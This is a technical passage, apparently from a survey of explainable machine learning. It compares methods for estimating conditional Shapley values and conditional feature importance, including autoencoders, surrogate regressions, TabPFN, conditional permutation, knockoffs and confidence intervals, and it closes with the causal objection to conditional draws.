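Frye and colleagues train one generative model for all coalitions. It builds on the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder $q_\phi(z \mid x)$ turns a data point into a distribution over a few hidden numbers $z$, and the decoder $p_\theta(x \mid z)$ turns $z$ back into a distribution over data points. To these they add a masked encoder $r_\psi(z \mid x_S)$, which has to produce a distribution over $z$ from the known features alone. The absent ones are set to −1, a value that never occurs in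 the data. Together, the masked encoder and the decoder give an estimate of the conditional distribution:

$$\hat p(x' \mid x_S) = \int p_\theta(x' \mid z)\; r_\psi(z \mid x_S)\, dz.$$

Training should make this probability high for real data, but the integral is hard to compute. The usual solution is to maximize a lower bound. Multiplying and dividing by $q_\phi(z \mid x')$ inside the integral turns it into an average over $q_\phi$, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

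$$\log \hat p(x' \mid x_S) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x')}\bigl[\log p_\theta(x' \mid z)\bigr] - \text{KL}\bigl(q_\phi(z \mid x') \,\|\, r_\psi(z \mid x_S)\bigr).$$

The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct a complete record from its hidden numbers. The second penalizes any difference between the two encoders' distributions. A further penalty, $\beta\,\text{KL}(q_\phi(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z))$, keeps the full encoder's distribution close to a standard normal, $p(z)$, so that similar records have similar hidden numbers. The full encoder is needed only for training. To make a draw afterwards, the analyst samples $z$ from the masked encoder and passes it through the decoder.

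The experiments compared 2, 4, 8 and 16 latent variables for each dataset. Two worked best for the eight Abalone measurements, which fits the idea that these data lie on a low-dimensional manifold.

Yeh and colleagues object that the draws may not match the known values. The decoder generates a whole new record, including the features that should stay fixed, and nothing forces it to reproduce those features exactly. When they trained such a model on small color photographs, the samples changed the color of a bird and the ear of a dog in parts of the picture that were not masked. The average is then conditional on values that only approximate $x_S$.

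An easy fix is to use the decoder's output only for the absent features and keep the observed values for the rest. Jullum and colleagues do this with a closely related autoencoder. The known values in the input are then correct, although the generated values may fit the decoder's altered version of the case slightly better than they fit the actual case.

### Estimating the average without any draws

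Shapley values require only the average output for each coalition, so an analyst can estimate that number directly. The key fact is that the conditional mean minimizes the expected squared error. Let $c$ be any guess at the model's output for a case with known values $x_S$. Writing $f(X) - c$ as $[f(X) - v(S)] + [v(S) - c]$ and squaring gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - c)^2 \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] = \text{Var}\bigl(f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr) + \bigl(v(S) - c\bigr)^2.$$

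The cross term vanishes because $f(X) - v(S)$ averages to zero among cases with these known values. The variance does not depend on $c$, so the best guess is $c = v(S)$.

Any regression method that minimizes squared error can therefore estimate $v(S)$, with the features in $S$ as inputs and the model's output as the target. To estimate $v(\{\text{age}\})$, the analyst runs the bank's model on every training applicant's real record, then regresses the outputs on age. The fitted value at 24 is the estimate. The explained model never receives a spliced input. This regression differs from the 1,024 retrained forests in the Drug Consumption test, which learned to predict real outcomes instead of another model's outputs.

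Fitting a separate regression for every coalition soon becomes slow. The alternative is a surrogate model, a single regression that accepts any coalition. Olsen and colleagues build its training data by copying each case once per coalition, replacing the absent values with zeros, and adding a column per feature that marks whether it is absent. The applicant who is 24, earns $30,000 and owes $20,000 then supplies six rows, all with the target 30%:

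| Age | Income | Debt | Age absent | Income absent | Debt absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 30,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 24 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 24 | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns distinguish an applicant with no debt from one whose debt is unknown. For a dataset of 1,000 cases, the table has 254,000 rows with 8 features and over 65 million with 16. Frye and colleagues avoid this growth by training a neural network on randomly masked cases, drawing a new coalition for each case at every step.

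An analyst has to fit new regressions for each model to be explained, whereas an estimate of the data distribution works for any model trained on the same data. Once the regressions are fitted, though, explanations take very little time to compute. In one simulation by Olsen and colleagues, the normal formulas took 37 minutes to explain 250 predictions, mainly because the explained model had to run nearly 16 million times. One of the regression methods took 100 seconds, and all but half a second of that was training.

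### Measuring error without knowing the answer

The true coalition values are unknown for real data, which seems to rule out any comparison of estimators. Frye and colleagues solved this with the same identity. Averaged over cases and coalitions, it says that an estimate $\hat v$ satisfies

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - \hat v(S))^2\bigr]}_{\text{measurable}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Var}(f(X) \mid X_S)\bigr]}_{\text{same for every method}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v(S) - \hat v(S))^2\bigr]}_{\text{error of the estimate}}.$$

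The left-hand side compares the estimate with the model's output on the complete record, and anyone can compute it on held-out data. The lower it is, the closer the estimated coalition values are to the true ones.

The figure cannot reach zero, because the known features don't fully determine the output. Suppose the bank's model gives half of all 24-year-olds a risk of 10% and the other half 50%. The correct value of $v(\{\text{age}\})$ is 30%, which differs from every individual output by 20 points, so even a perfect estimate scores $0.2^2 = 0.04$. This minimum is usually unknown, so we can use the measure to rank methods but not to tell how good the best one is.

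It also scores coalition values rather than Shapley values, and errors in different coalition values can cancel out when the Shapley formula subtracts one from another. In simulations where Olsen and colleagues could calculate the true Shapley values, methods with lower scores still tended to have more accurate Shapley values, and the relationship was nearly linear.

Sampling methods also have slightly higher measured error because averaging $B$ draws adds random noise to $\hat v$, which raises the error by the conditional variance divided by $B$. With 20 draws, a perfect sampler has an error 5% above the minimum possible. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, whose confidence intervals require unbiased error estimates, removes this excess by splitting the draws into two halves, computing an average from each, and multiplying the two errors instead of squaring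 one.

Frye and colleagues used the measure to compare their two methods with marginal draws on four datasets, including MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Marginal draws | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census Income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
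| MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

The surrogate had the lowest error on all four, as expected, since it was trained to minimize that error. It also varied less across ten repetitions of the training, and needed about a tenth as many model runs for the same precision.

The Drug Consumption row is the most informative because its lowest possible error, 0.0436, is known from exact matching. Subtracting it leaves avoidable errors of 0.0198 for marginal draws, 0.0100 for the autoencoder and 0.0005 for the surrogate. The square roots of these give the typical error in the coalition value, which is 14 percentage points for marginal draws, 10 for the autoencoder and 2 for the surrogate, although part of the autoencoder's error may be noise from its draws. These differences are hard to see in the raw scores, where the autoencoder's is only about a fifth higher than the surrogate's. Even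 so, the two methods gave broadly similar Shapley values when averaged over the data, so much of the autoencoder's error must have canceled out.

### A surrogate that memorizes its training data

Yeh and colleagues raise a more basic objection to surrogates. Their Proposition 1 concerns the surrogate with the lowest possible error on a finite training set. For any coalition and any known values, only the training cases with exactly those values affect the best prediction, which is their average because the average minimizes squared error. This surrogate therefore gives the same results as exact matching, including equal credit for every feature when all values are unique.

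The proof is correct, but whether it describes surrogates in practice depends on how people train them. Yeh and colleagues concede that strong regularization, meaning any restriction that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, can prevent this outcome. Analysts can also detect it with held-out data. Suppose a surrogate has memorized its training set and treats each new case like its nearest neighbor on the known features. The neighbor's output and the new case's output are then like two independent draws from the same conditional distribution, so their expected squared difference is about twice the variance. The surrogate would have a training error of zero but a held-out error of about twice the floor. An analyst who chooses settings by held-out error would therefore pick a smoother surrogate.

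Frye and colleagues chose their settings this way, and the errors in their table come from test data. However, their search covered only three layer sizes and two learning rates, and the surrogate for the Drug Consumption data trained for a fixed 10,000 passes instead of stopping when the held-out error began to rise. Explaining cases that were not in the surrogate's training data is also safer, because memorization does the most harm on the training cases.

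Held-out error is an average, so it is a poor measure of accuracy on rare inputs. Yeh and colleagues also fitted a surrogate to their three-feature example by regression on nearest neighbors. Even with 100,000 data points, the ignored feature received more credit than the other two did on average. The explained value of 10 lies ten standard deviations from the mean, so the surrogate had no comparable training data, and a bad prediction there would hardly change its average error.

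They also object that a surrogate depends only on the model's outputs at the data points and ignores its behavior elsewhere. Sampling methods do run the model on new inputs, and so provide more information about it from the same data. But training a surrogate requires only records to run the model on, not their true outcomes, so a bank could add thousands of applications whose outcomes it never learned.

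### Which estimator to use

No method is the most accurate on all data. Olsen and colleagues compared most of the methods above on simulated data with eight normally distributed features, 1,000 training cases and 250 cases to explain. Because they knew the distribution, they could compare each estimate with the true Shapley values. The normal formulas and the copula were usually the most accurate, as expected for normal data. On data from a skewed distribution with heavy tails, the normal formulas were no longer among the most accurate. Formulas for that distribution ranked first, and an autoencoder ranked second.

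Marginal draws did well when features were independent but were often the worst choice when dependence was strong. They also did relatively better with only 100 training cases, which are too few to learn the dependence.

The best regression method depended on the model being explained. Fitting a linear regression for each coalition was the most accurate of all the methods for a linear model with correlated features, because the conditional averages are then linear too, but it did badly when the model included products of features. The paper recommends a regression method of the same form as the explained model, such as a tree-based method for a random forest.

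Their results on real data are less favorable to the surrogate of Frye and colleagues than the original table. On red wine data, their version of the surrogate had an error of 0.170, compared with 0.145 for marginal draws. On the 1994 census data, the surrogate's error was 0.085, compared with 0.041 for marginal draws. Frye and colleagues had found the opposite order on the same census. The two comparisons explained different models and weighted coalitions differently, and the later one tested only 162 people, so the figures don't directly contradict each other. They show that a surrogate can be worse than the method it is meant to replace, so an analyst should measure its error before using it.

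### TabPFN

Separate regressions tend to be more accurate than a single surrogate, but training thousands of neural networks is impractical. In February 2026, Lars Olsen and Dennis Christensen avoided this training in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a training table and new rows as input and predicts the missing column for those rows in a single pass, with no further training. To estimate $v(S)$ for each coalition $S$, they give it the columns in $S$ and the explained model's outputs.

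TabPFN was also tested as a surrogate. The most direct method, supplying the full table once and marking the absent features of each new row as missing, failed badly, probably because TabPFN's synthetic training tables rarely had entire columns missing. On data about diabetes patients, the newer version's error was above 0.4, compared with about 0.2 for marginal draws. Masking the supplied table as well worked much better, but TabPFN accepts only about 50,000 rows, which leaves three rows for each of the 16,382 coalitions of the census data. Using a separate masked table for each coalition size helped further. None of these surrogates was as accurate overall as running TabPFN separately for each coalition.

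The table below compares the separate runs with the best earlier methods on five datasets. The ranges cover three versions of TabPFN, each using either one pass or the average of eight. The autoencoder is related to the one by Frye and colleagues, and projection pursuit regression fits a sum of smooth functions, each applied to a weighted sum of the features.

| Dataset (features) | Explained model | Marginal draws | Best sampling method | Best earlier regression | TabPFN |
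|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone without sex (7) | projection pursuit | 8.68 | 1.182 (autoencoder, 2.6 hours) | 1.169 (projection pursuit, 2 minutes) | 1.135–1.138 (0.5–2 minutes) |
| Abalone with sex (8) | projection pursuit | 9.14 | 1.180 (autoencoder, 12 hours) | 1.185 (projection pursuit, 4 minutes) | 1.142–1.148 (1–4 minutes) |
| Diabetes (10) | linear | 0.196 | 0.127 (normal formulas, 3 minutes) | 0.126 (linear, 2 seconds) | 0.125–0.126 (4–14 minutes) |
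| Red wine (11) | random forest | 0.145 | 0.088 (similar cases, 2.6 hours) | 0.071 (random forests, 9 hours) | 0.129–0.145 (8–29 minutes) |
| Census (14) | boosted trees | 0.041 | 0.027 (autoencoder, 5.5 days) | 0.026 (boosted trees, 35 days) | 0.029–0.030 (11 hours–3 days) |

TabPFN had the lowest error on the first three datasets. Its lead on Abalone was about 3%, but if most of the remaining error there is unavoidable, as it may be, the error in the coalition values fell by a larger percentage. On the diabetes data, a plain linear regression did almost as well and took two seconds.

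The times are only roughly comparable, because those for TabPFN are elapsed times on a graphics card, while the others are totals across all processor cores. The 35 days of computation for boosted trees would take much less elapsed time on a large server. Still, a single pass of TabPFN took 11 hours on the census data and was about as accurate as the average of eight passes.

Tree-based regressions still do better than TabPFN when the explained model is itself made of trees, because such a model's output jumps at each split and TabPFN is better at smooth functions. The paper describes TabPFN as only marginally worse in these cases. That is fair for the census data but not for the wine data, where its error was about twice that of the random forests and most versions did no better than marginal draws. The exception, with an error of 0.129, was the version with additional training on real tables,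 but the paper acknowledges that those tables may have included some of the test datasets.

### Software and fewer coalitions

Most packages for computing Shapley values offer only marginal draws. The main exception is the R package shapr (Jullum and colleagues, 2025), which has a Python version called shaprpy. It includes similar cases, the normal formulas, the copula, conditional trees, an autoencoder, frequency counts for purely categorical data, and both kinds of regression.

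It also reduces the number of coalitions. Shapley values are the solution of a weighted regression, the numbers $\phi_0, \dots, \phi_n$ that minimize

$$\sum_{S} k(S)\Bigl(\phi_0 + \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j - v(S)\Bigr)^2, \qquad k(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

with a very large weight for the empty and full coalitions. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP solves this with a random sample of coalitions, in which those with large weights are more likely to appear. The shapr package adds two refinements. Whenever it samples a coalition, it also includes the complementary one, and it corrects the weights for the chance that a coalition was never sampled. In experiments, these changes gave the same accuracy with 5% to 50% as many coalitions. The package can add coalitions in batches and stop once the Shapley values have settled down. For conditional trees or separate regressions, each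 coalition it skips is one less model to fit.

Users have to choose an estimation method because shapr has no default. To help them compare methods, shapr reports the error measure of Frye and colleagues with every set of explanations. It calculates this error on the cases it explains, so this is a held-out error only if those cases were not in the training data.

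## Conditional permutation and retraining as measures of overall importance

Measuring a feature's importance over a whole dataset requires far fewer conditional distributions than computing Shapley values. Permutation importance replaces one feature at a time and keeps all the others, so a table with 14 features needs 14 conditional distributions instead of 16,382. An analyst can also avoid replacement values by retraining the model without the feature.

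### Four alternatives to permutation importance

Hooker and Mentch define four measures that avoid extrapolation. Each compares the error of the original model $f$ on the real data with a second error:

| Measure | Source of the second error | Extra models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional redraw | $f$, after redrawing column $j$ given the other features | a model of feature $j$ given the others |
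| Drop and retrain | a new model trained without column $j$ | the new model |
| Permute and retrain | a new model trained with column $j$ shuffled | the new model |
| Redraw and retrain | a new model trained with column $j$ redrawn | both |

To score debt in the loan data, a conditional redraw gives each applicant a new debt that suits their age and income, and then runs the bank's model. Dropping and retraining deletes the debt column and trains a new model on age and income. In symbols, these two measures are

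$$\text{VI}_j^{C} = \sum_{i=1}^N \bigl[L(y_i, f(x_i^{c,j})) - L(y_i, f(x_i))\bigr], \qquad \text{VI}_j^{D} = \sum_{i=1}^N \bigl[L(y_i, f^{-j}(x_{i,-j})) - L(y_i, f(x_i))\bigr]$$

where $x_i^{c,j}$ is row $i$ with a redrawn value of feature $j$, and $f^{-j}$ is the model trained without that feature. The other two measures have the same form as $\text{VI}_j^D$, but their new models keep a useless version of column $j$ during training. All the retrained models make their predictions for real rows.

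Every measure needs at least one more model because the bank's model contains no information about which debts go with which incomes or what the bank could have predicted without knowing debts.

Replacing a column with noise instead of deleting it keeps the number of features the same, which makes the old and new models easier to compare statistically. Mentch and Zhou found in 2020 that adding even a shuffled column can improve predictions when the outcome is very noisy. This is why Hooker and colleagues regard redrawing and retraining as "essentially the gold standard".

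Retraining, as with the 1,024 forests in the Drug Consumption test, measures how well a new model can predict without the feature, whereas a conditional redraw tests the model that the bank uses. The retraining score for debt is near zero if a new model could predict just as well with income, even if the bank's model relies heavily on debt.

### The linear case

The draft's Theorem 2 gives these scores for a linear regression, with squared error as the loss. It assumes that the expected value of feature $j$ is a linear function of the other features. Let $\delta_{ij}$ be the residual from predicting $x_{ij}$ in this way. Then, apart from small estimation errors,

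$$\mathbb{E}[\text{VI}_j^{C}] = 2\hat\beta_j^2 \sum_i \text{Var}(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,-j}), \qquad \text{VI}_j^{D} = \hat\beta_j^2 \sum_i \delta_{ij}^2.$$

A feature's real and redrawn values share the part that the other features predict and differ only in their residuals. The average squared difference between two independent residuals is twice their variance, which explains the factor of 2. When the analyst drops the feature instead, the other coefficients adjust to account for the predictable part, so the new model's prediction for each row lacks only $\hat\beta_j\delta_{ij}$.

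For the two measures that retrain with a noise column, Hooker and Mentch give $2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i\delta_{ij}^2$, twice the value for dropping the feature. The factor of 2 looks like a mistake. A least-squares fit gives the noise column a coefficient close to zero, so the new model is almost the same as one trained without that column. Its score should therefore also be $\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i\delta_{ij}^2$. The ranking of the features is the same either way.

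Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 1, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with one other feature. The other feature explains 81% of its variance, leaving 0.19 unexplained. Importance per observation is 2 under ordinary permutation, 0.38 under conditional redraws and 0.19 when the feature is dropped and the model retrained. If the two features were independent, the scores would be 2, 2 and 1.

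Hooker and Mentch also computed all four measures in their ten-feature simulation, using ten datasets of 200 observations. Apart from random variation, the measures ranked the features in the same order for forests, neural networks and linear regressions. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, all four measures ranked these two features lower than when they were independent. The rankings now agree across the three kinds of model because none of the models has to extrapolate, but the scores no longer follow the coefficients.

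### Duplicates that both look unimportant

The fall in rank is large. For uniform features with a Gaussian copula, one can work out the conditional variance exactly, and the importance of $x_1$ per observation under conditional redraws is

$$\frac{1}{6} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho^2}{2}.$$

This importance falls from 0.167 at a correlation of 0 to 0.034 at 0.9. The feature $x_7$, whose coefficient is only half as large, has an importance of 0.042. At a correlation of 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both have an importance of zero, even though a model with neither of them would be much worse.

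An analyst who deletes all low-scoring features at once could therefore lose both copies of a useful signal. Deleting one feature at a time and recalculating the scores is safer. If $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ and both features have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, dropping either one raises the mean squared error by 0.19. After $x_2$ is dropped, the coefficient of $x_1$ rises to 1.9, and dropping $x_1$ too would raise the error by another 3.61.

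Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or permuting such pairs together and retraining. In this example, removing both features raises the loss by $1 + 1 + 2(0.9) = 3.8$, ten times the sum of the two separate scores. In the ten-feature simulation, removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together would raise the loss by 0.315, compared with 0.188 for $x_{10}$, the strongest single feature. They also suggest dividing each score by the feature's unpredictable variance to undo the reduction, but this correction is exact only for linear models.

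To test pairs, the analyst has to know which ones matter, because each pair or triple needs its own retrained model, and a table with 14 features has 91 pairs and 364 triples. In some datasets, the features overlap far more. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* cites Bradley Efron's work on gene activity in prostate cancer, where individual genes can look unimportant because many combinations of genes predict the disease.

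### Temperature in the bike-sharing data

Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest on a public dataset of hourly bicycle rentals to predict the logarithm of the number of rentals from 14 features. They compared its standard permutation scores with scores from permuting and retraining.

Many features ranked similarly under ordinary permutation and retraining, but temperature ranked high under the first and low under the second. A screening procedure based on the ordinary permutation scores might have kept temperature and discarded the year, which could have harmed later analysis.

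A forest retrained without temperature can largely reconstruct it from the "feels-like" temperature, the month and the season, so temperature's low score doesn't mean that cyclists ignore the weather. Nobody knows the correct ranking for these data, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap comes from extrapolation and how much from this overlap between columns.

### Shuffling within groups

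The conditional shuffle is older than these papers. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) introduced it with an example about hospitals. Hospitals with more surgical complications also have higher death rates, but the association disappears among patients who are equally ill. If we know how ill the patients are, the complication rate adds little or nothing to a prediction of deaths.

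Ordinary shuffling breaks a feature's relationship with both the outcome and the other features. Breaking either can raise the error, so a feature can get a positive score even if it adds no new information about the outcome. Shuffling only among cases with similar values of the other features mostly preserves the feature's relationship with them.

Strobl and colleagues use the forest's own splits to define "similar". Suppose one tree splits income at $40,000 and $90,000 and age at 30. Extending these cuts across the whole dataset gives a grid of six cells, and the method shuffles debt among the applicants in each cell. It repeats this for every tree, using the rows the tree was not trained on, and averages the results. The grid usually includes only features noticeably correlated with the one being scored.

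A test of conditional permutation used simulated data with 12 normally distributed features, the first four of which had pairwise correlations of 0.9. Features 1 and 2 had coefficients of 5, and the independent features 5 and 6 had coefficients of −5. Ordinary permutation greatly overstated the importance of the correlated features. With conditional permutation, features 1 and 2 scored about the same as 5 and 6. Feature 4, which had a coefficient of zero, still scored too high, though by less than with ordinary permutation.

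Strobl and colleagues treat the near-equal scores as a success because they match the coefficients. But a fully conditional measure would give unequal scores. The other three correlated features predict 87% of the variance of feature 1, so by Theorem 2 feature 1 should have only about 13% of the importance of feature 5. The grid is apparently too coarse to remove most of the dependence.

Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, describe importance measures as points on a scale from how well a feature predicts on its own to how much it adds to all the other features. A company choosing a single screening test for a disease should pick the test that predicts best on its own. If doctors already use one test and the company is choosing a second, it should pick the test that adds most to the existing one.

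A threshold moves the conditional shuffle along this scale by setting how strongly another feature must be associated with the scored one to enter the grid. Strobl and colleagues argued that conditioning too strictly does no harm in theory. In practice, as Debeer and Strobl note, a very fine grid leaves little to shuffle. If every cell contains only one case, the shuffle changes nothing and every feature scores zero.

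### Knockoffs

A related method creates an artificial copy of every feature, called a knockoff, to serve as a control. The knockoffs must be generated without using the outcome, and swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. This swapping condition is stricter than the one for a conditional redraw, which only has to fit the other original features. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) select a feature only if it appears much more closely related to the outcome than its knockoff does. The method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected features that add no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. This guarantee holds for any sample size and any relationship between the features and the outcome, but it requires knowing the distribution of the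 features. That is most realistic in areas such as genetics, where researchers often have plenty of data on the features alone. On Crohn's disease data, the method yielded twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

Conditional redraws need the same kind of knowledge, but they have some protection against mistakes. In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove that if either the predictive model or the conditional sampler is valid, the method correctly identifies features that add nothing, a property they call double robustness.

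If the predictive model has correctly learned to ignore a feature, changing that feature's values has no effect on the predictions, however poor the sampler is. If the sampler is correct and the feature adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features, a redrawn value has the same relationship to the outcome and the other features as the real value. The model's average error on new data therefore stays the same, even if the model uses the feature.

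This second case applies to the earlier two-feature forest, in which ordinary permutation gave the useless feature $x_2$ a positive score. With correct conditional redraws, the expected score of $x_2$ on new data is zero, even without repairing the forest.

### Shuffled residuals and narrow intervals

Borgonovo and colleagues propose three measures that restrict the changes to realistic values. One converts every column to normal scores, as in a Gaussian copula model. It then predicts the scores of feature $j$ from those of the other features, shuffles the residuals among the rows, adds them to the predictions and converts the results back to the original scale. This last conversion keeps every new value within the range of the data. If the features follow a Gaussian copula, the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones.

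Their second measure uses the same conversion but replaces the normal scores with knockoffs. The third builds on accumulated local effects plots, which divide a feature's range into narrow intervals. For each case, this measure moves the feature only to the two ends of the interval containing its real value and records the change in the model's output.

They tested all three on the ten-feature simulation with a correlation of 0.9. Shuffled residuals and knockoffs gave results close to the correct ones for the linear regression and the neural network, and more variable results for the forest. Their reference value for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.0332, close to the exact 0.034, but their reference values for the independent features are about 5% too high (0.1756 instead of 0.1667 for $x_3$), so small differences from these values mean little.

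The interval method did less well. Its basic index is half the average squared change in output across an interval. With $K$ equal intervals, a linear model with coefficient $\beta$ gets $\beta^2/(2K^2)$, which depends on the analyst's choice of $K$ but not on the correlation. A second version divides each change by the interval's width, so it measures the squared slope. It ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ level with $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, as ordinary permutation does for a linear model, but without moving points far from the data. However, a tree's output jumps at each split, so this index grows without limit as the intervals narrow.

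On the Boston Housing data, shuffling the residuals cut the importance of crime rate in the linear regression from about 95 to 0.65. Highway access and the tax rate were then the two most important features, as they were for the neural network. But the two copula-based methods gave very different scores for large-lot zoning, 0.72 with shuffled residuals and 54 with knockoffs.

Both methods estimate twice the total Sobol index if the features follow a Gaussian copula and the model predicts perfectly. The total Sobol index is the average variance that remains in the model's output when all the other features are known. The 75-fold gap between the two estimates suggests that these assumptions fail badly for this column. Most areas of Boston have no large-lot zoning, so most of the column is tied at zero, and normal scores suit continuous data much better. The smaller estimate looks more plausible,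 but there is no known answer to check it against.

### Confidence intervals for conditional Shapley importance

Shapley values offer another way to deal with duplicates, because they also count what a feature adds when its duplicate is absent. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, a paper by Agostino Gnasso from September 2026, scores each coalition by how closely its conditional average matches the model's full output,

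$$V(S) = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - v(S))^2\bigr],$$

and takes the Shapley values of $V$. These add up to the variance of the model's output. For $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ with correlation 0.9, either feature adds 3.61 if it joins first and 0.19 if it joins second, so each gets 1.9. Dropping and retraining gave each of them only 0.19.

Gnasso's main contribution is a confidence interval for each score. The method splits the data into three parts, fits a copula on two of them, and uses it to calculate the contribution of each case in the third. It repeats this for each part, then averages the contributions and calculates the standard error from their variation between cases.

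The proof that 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time in large samples needs four assumptions:

- The features are continuous, and their density stays above some positive minimum throughout a bounded region. This rules out categorical features and, strictly speaking, normal ones.
- The error of the fitted model shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is now the number of cases. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data.
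- The error of the estimated copula shrinks equally fast. The paper assumes this rate for flexible vine copulas and does not prove it.
- Contributions vary between cases by a finite, nonzero amount, and change smoothly with the coalition values.

A feature with no importance violates the last assumption because its true contribution is zero for every case. In a simulation, the test still wrongly flagged such a feature as important only 5% of the time, as intended.

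With five independent normal features and 500 cases, the intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of trials, depending on the feature. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, their coverage fell to 73% and 68%. Fitting a Gaussian copula to data with a different kind of dependence gave coverage of 80% and 88% for the affected pair.

More data made the problem worse. These are the results for $x_1$ at a correlation of 0.9, where the model is $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$:

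| Cases | Actual standard deviation of the estimates | Reported standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 46% |

Gnasso attributes this to the conditional distributions becoming nearly degenerate when one feature almost determines another. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, the paper recommends reporting a single score for the whole group of features, or a bootstrap standard error, computed by repeating the estimate on resampled data.

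A simpler cause may be that the method averages over 30 random orders in which features can join, rather than all possible orders. Here $x_1$ adds 8.41 if it joins before $x_2$ and only 0.76 if it joins after, so the score depends heavily on how many of the sampled orders put $x_1$ ahead. If all the cases in each third of the data share the same 30 orders, chance variation in the 90 orders gives the estimate a standard deviation of $7.65 \times 0.5/\sqrt{90} = 0.40$, however many cases there are. Combined with the reported standard errors, this predicts total standard deviations of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43, close to the actual ones.

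The paper tested whether more orders improved coverage, but only with independent features, where order makes no difference in this linear model. If this explanation is right, pairing each sampled order with its reverse would remove most of the problem, because $x_1$ would then join before $x_2$ exactly half the time.

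## The objection that conditional draws credit features the model does not use

Conditional draws can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, as in the Gaussian example, where the unused feature got 0.45 and the used one 0.55. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this makes conditional Shapley values wrong in principle, even when they are estimated accurately. In their view, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values incorrectly, and the marginal approximation in the software happened to be right. By their argument, replacing that approximation with better conditional estimates, as Aas, Jullum and Løland did, makes SHAP worse.

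### Two equal features, one of them unused

Their example has the same two binary features as before, always equal and each 1 half the time, and a model that returns the first one, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. For the input $(1, 1)$, the coalition values are:

| Known features | Marginal draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

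The two columns differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The features are always equal, so every conditional draw then has $x_1 = 1$ and the average output is 1. A marginal draw takes $x_1$ from a random row, so the average stays at 0.5.

With conditional draws, feature 2, which the model does not use, contributes 0.5 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 1/4. Feature 1 also gets 1/4. With marginal draws, feature 2 contributes nothing in either order and gets 0, while feature 1 gets 1/2. For the input $(0, 0)$, feature 2's Shapley value with conditional draws is −1/4.

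Crediting $x_2$ does not violate the dummy axiom, although it seems to. The axiom requires zero credit only for a feature that makes no difference to the value function $v$, and under conditional draws $x_2$ does make a difference to $v$. Janzing and colleagues reply that users care about whether the model $f$ depends on a feature. Sundararajan and Najmi had already noticed this mismatch between $v$ and $f$, and their version of the axiom requires zero credit for any feature whose value never changes the output of $f$.

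### Changing an entry on the form

The deeper argument is about causes. Judea Pearl's theory of causality distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value, written $do(X_1 = x_1)$. Suppose a hidden common cause makes $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ move together, and all three influence $Y$. Observing a high $X_1$ suggests that $X_2$ and $X_3$ are high too. Forcing $X_1$ to be high tells us nothing about them, so their distribution stays as it was:

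$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1, x_2, x_3]\; p(x_2, x_3)\, dx_2\, dx_3.$$

Janzing and colleagues apply this to the computer program itself. They separate an applicant's true income from the number in the income field of the bank's form. The program's output depends only on the fields. Typing 200,000 into the income field doesn't alter the debt field, whatever the relationship between income and debt in the real world. The other fields therefore keep their usual distribution, and

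$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

which is the marginal value function. The absent features also keep their relationships with one another, so the argument supports drawing them all from a single row instead of separately.

This reasoning is correct for anyone who wants to know what the program does when somebody changes an entry, but it doesn't prove that every explanation should answer that question.

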